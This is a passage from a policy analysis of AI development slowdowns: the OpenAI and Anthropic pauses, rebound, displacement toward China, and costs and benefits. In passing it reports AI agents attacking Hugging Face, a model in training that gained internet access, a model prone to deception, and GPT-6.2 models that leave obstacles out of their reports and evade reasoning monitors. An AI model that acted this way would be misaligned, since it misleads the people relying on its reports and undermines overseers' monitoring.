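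| Anthropic moves pretraining from November to January | Internal scores in 2026 and 2027, compared with sealed forecasts |

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The claim is plausible, but OpenAI gave no figure for the cost or the delays. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Outsiders don't know when the largest run was originally due to start, so they can't tell whether it was delayed by a few days or several weeks.

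OpenAI stressed to reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even so, the two-week halt came before Amodei's essay and the White House accord, so a pacing framework based on either could not have caused it. For any later pause, an evaluator should ask how much of it a careful company would have made anyway after a similar breach.

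OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a model in training was found to have gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's own count of 11 days and says that the pause also covered internal use of the frontier models. OpenAI's list of releases includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, so customers were still getting new models while training of the frontier models was paused.

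GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI dropped it. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Users therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade and received a later version. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra slowed the frontier only if GPT-6.2 Astra also finished training later than it otherwise would have.

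OpenAI's progress doesn't seem to have stalled, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost. But nobody knows what OpenAI would have had by November without the interruptions. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", which is a claim about releases rather than the frontier. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios interviews, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models stronger than any public one in mathematics, science and AI research, and some of those models may never be released.

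The effect of Anthropic's pause on training environments is just as hard to assess. Two of the internal models in METR's chart finished training between August and October, so the pause did not stop Anthropic from producing stronger models, though it may have delayed them.

The postponed pretraining is a better candidate for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. At a pace of 28.5 points a year, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by at most about 3.3 points. The delay's actual effect can't be known until the model exists. By early December, neither company nor any evaluator appeared to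 have published an estimate of how much any of these steps had slowed progress at the frontier.

### Rebound and displacement

A rebound can cancel a slowdown after the framework ends. Suppose developers stop frontier training for a year but keep buying chips and studying algorithms. If their computing power and the efficiency of their methods both triple during that year, the first run afterwards can have nine times the effective compute of the last run before the halt, the same as if they had never stopped. The halt would then delay models during the year but have almost no effect afterwards, except to the extent that lost revenue led developers to buy fewer chips or researchers learned less without new models to study.

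AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. It considers this a greater danger under long international agreements than under a domestic framework lasting about a year. For the international case, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would remove the chips that make a sudden restart attractive. A milder remedy would be to phase out the limit over many months while evaluators continue to measure the pace, since an evaluation that stops on the framework's last day will miss the rebound.

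Displacement can happen while the framework is still in force. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Critics contrast these releases with Anthropic's delay, but Google had probably trained most of the models before Anthropic announced it, so the timing alone is weak evidence of displacement. Better evidence would be Anthropic's customers, staff or rented chips moving to Google, followed by faster progress there than Google had planned. Displacement can also happen within one company, for example if it uses the chips from a halted training run to generate data for the next one.

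### The lead over China

The largest worry about displacement is that China would overtake the United States. AI Futures Project estimates the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. These estimates imply that China would advance at one third to two thirds of the present pace, since it would take 12 months to make 4 to 8 months of progress.

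Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might buy only about six months. They want an agreement that includes China, but expect that even this would hold for only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, unless it were enforced worldwide. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger, especially if the question is whether China would then push the frontier much further itself. Catching up is a separate question, because a developer can reach the frontier by copying but can't move past it that way. Axios, by contrast, describes American companies and policymakers who fear that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already closing the gap.

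How much China depends on American work matters even more under a partial slowdown. Suppose America leads by six months and China now advances just as fast. If China would keep that pace on its own, halving the American pace would use up the lead in 12 months. If half of China's pace comes from copying American progress, and only that half slows in proportion to America's pace, the lead would last 24 months.

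The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China came too close. That would require noticing China's gains in time. A lead is easier to measure than a change of pace, because an evaluator only has to compare the dates on which each side's models reached the same score. But this comparison could miss any stronger models that Chinese companies haven't released.

Racing ahead may not preserve the lead. AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against theft by a state, so China could obtain a very capable model soon after an American company trained it. Suppose a full-speed race gives a six-month lead, with a 50% chance that theft wipes it out, for an average lead of three months. A slower approach that gives a four-month lead and cuts the chance of theft to 10% has an average lead of 3.6 months. The slower approach keeps this advantage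 only if companies use the time to improve their security and China doesn't speed up on its own.

### Counting costs and benefits

Some costs appear in a developer's accounts. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A delayed release also costs the developer the extra revenue the new model would have brought. If a developer earns $65 billion a year and the new model would add 20% to that, a six-week delay costs about $1.5 billion. Society loses less than that if customers buy from a competitor, and more if no competitor offers anything as useful.

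Wider economic effects are easy to count twice. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A slowdown might lower share prices, but these mostly reflect expected profits, so an evaluator should not add the fall in prices to the lost profits. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge risks that are harder to express in money, including that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers.

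OpenAI used its September pause to let teams of AI agents attack its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those systems to the internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired its own weaknesses and told the maintainers of the affected software. This work was valuable, but the company might eventually have run the same tests without a pause, so only security gains that would otherwise have come later or not at all count as a benefit of stopping. It also matters whether outsiders have confirmed the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which found further vulnerabilities in a separate review, had not verified them,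 according to The Straits Times.

Better security doesn't necessarily mean better-behaved models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. So the extra weeks did not produce a model clearly safer than the one OpenAI released in September, though they may have produced one much safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, which users would otherwise have had.

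Some people think that any deliberate slowdown does harm. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends on regulators nobody has made trustworthy, and that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Others emphasise the people who would die waiting for new treatments. If AI would lead to treatments that save 10 million lives a year, a framework that delays them by 11 months would result in about 9.2 million preventable deaths. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that, with 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.12 percentage points would save more lives on average.

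That reply fails if the slowdown reduces the risk by less than this, or increases it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The comparison also changes if the main danger is an expensive cyberattack instead of extinction. If a slowdown costs $50 billion and the attack would cause $500 billion in damage, the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of the attack by 10 percentage points to pay for itself.
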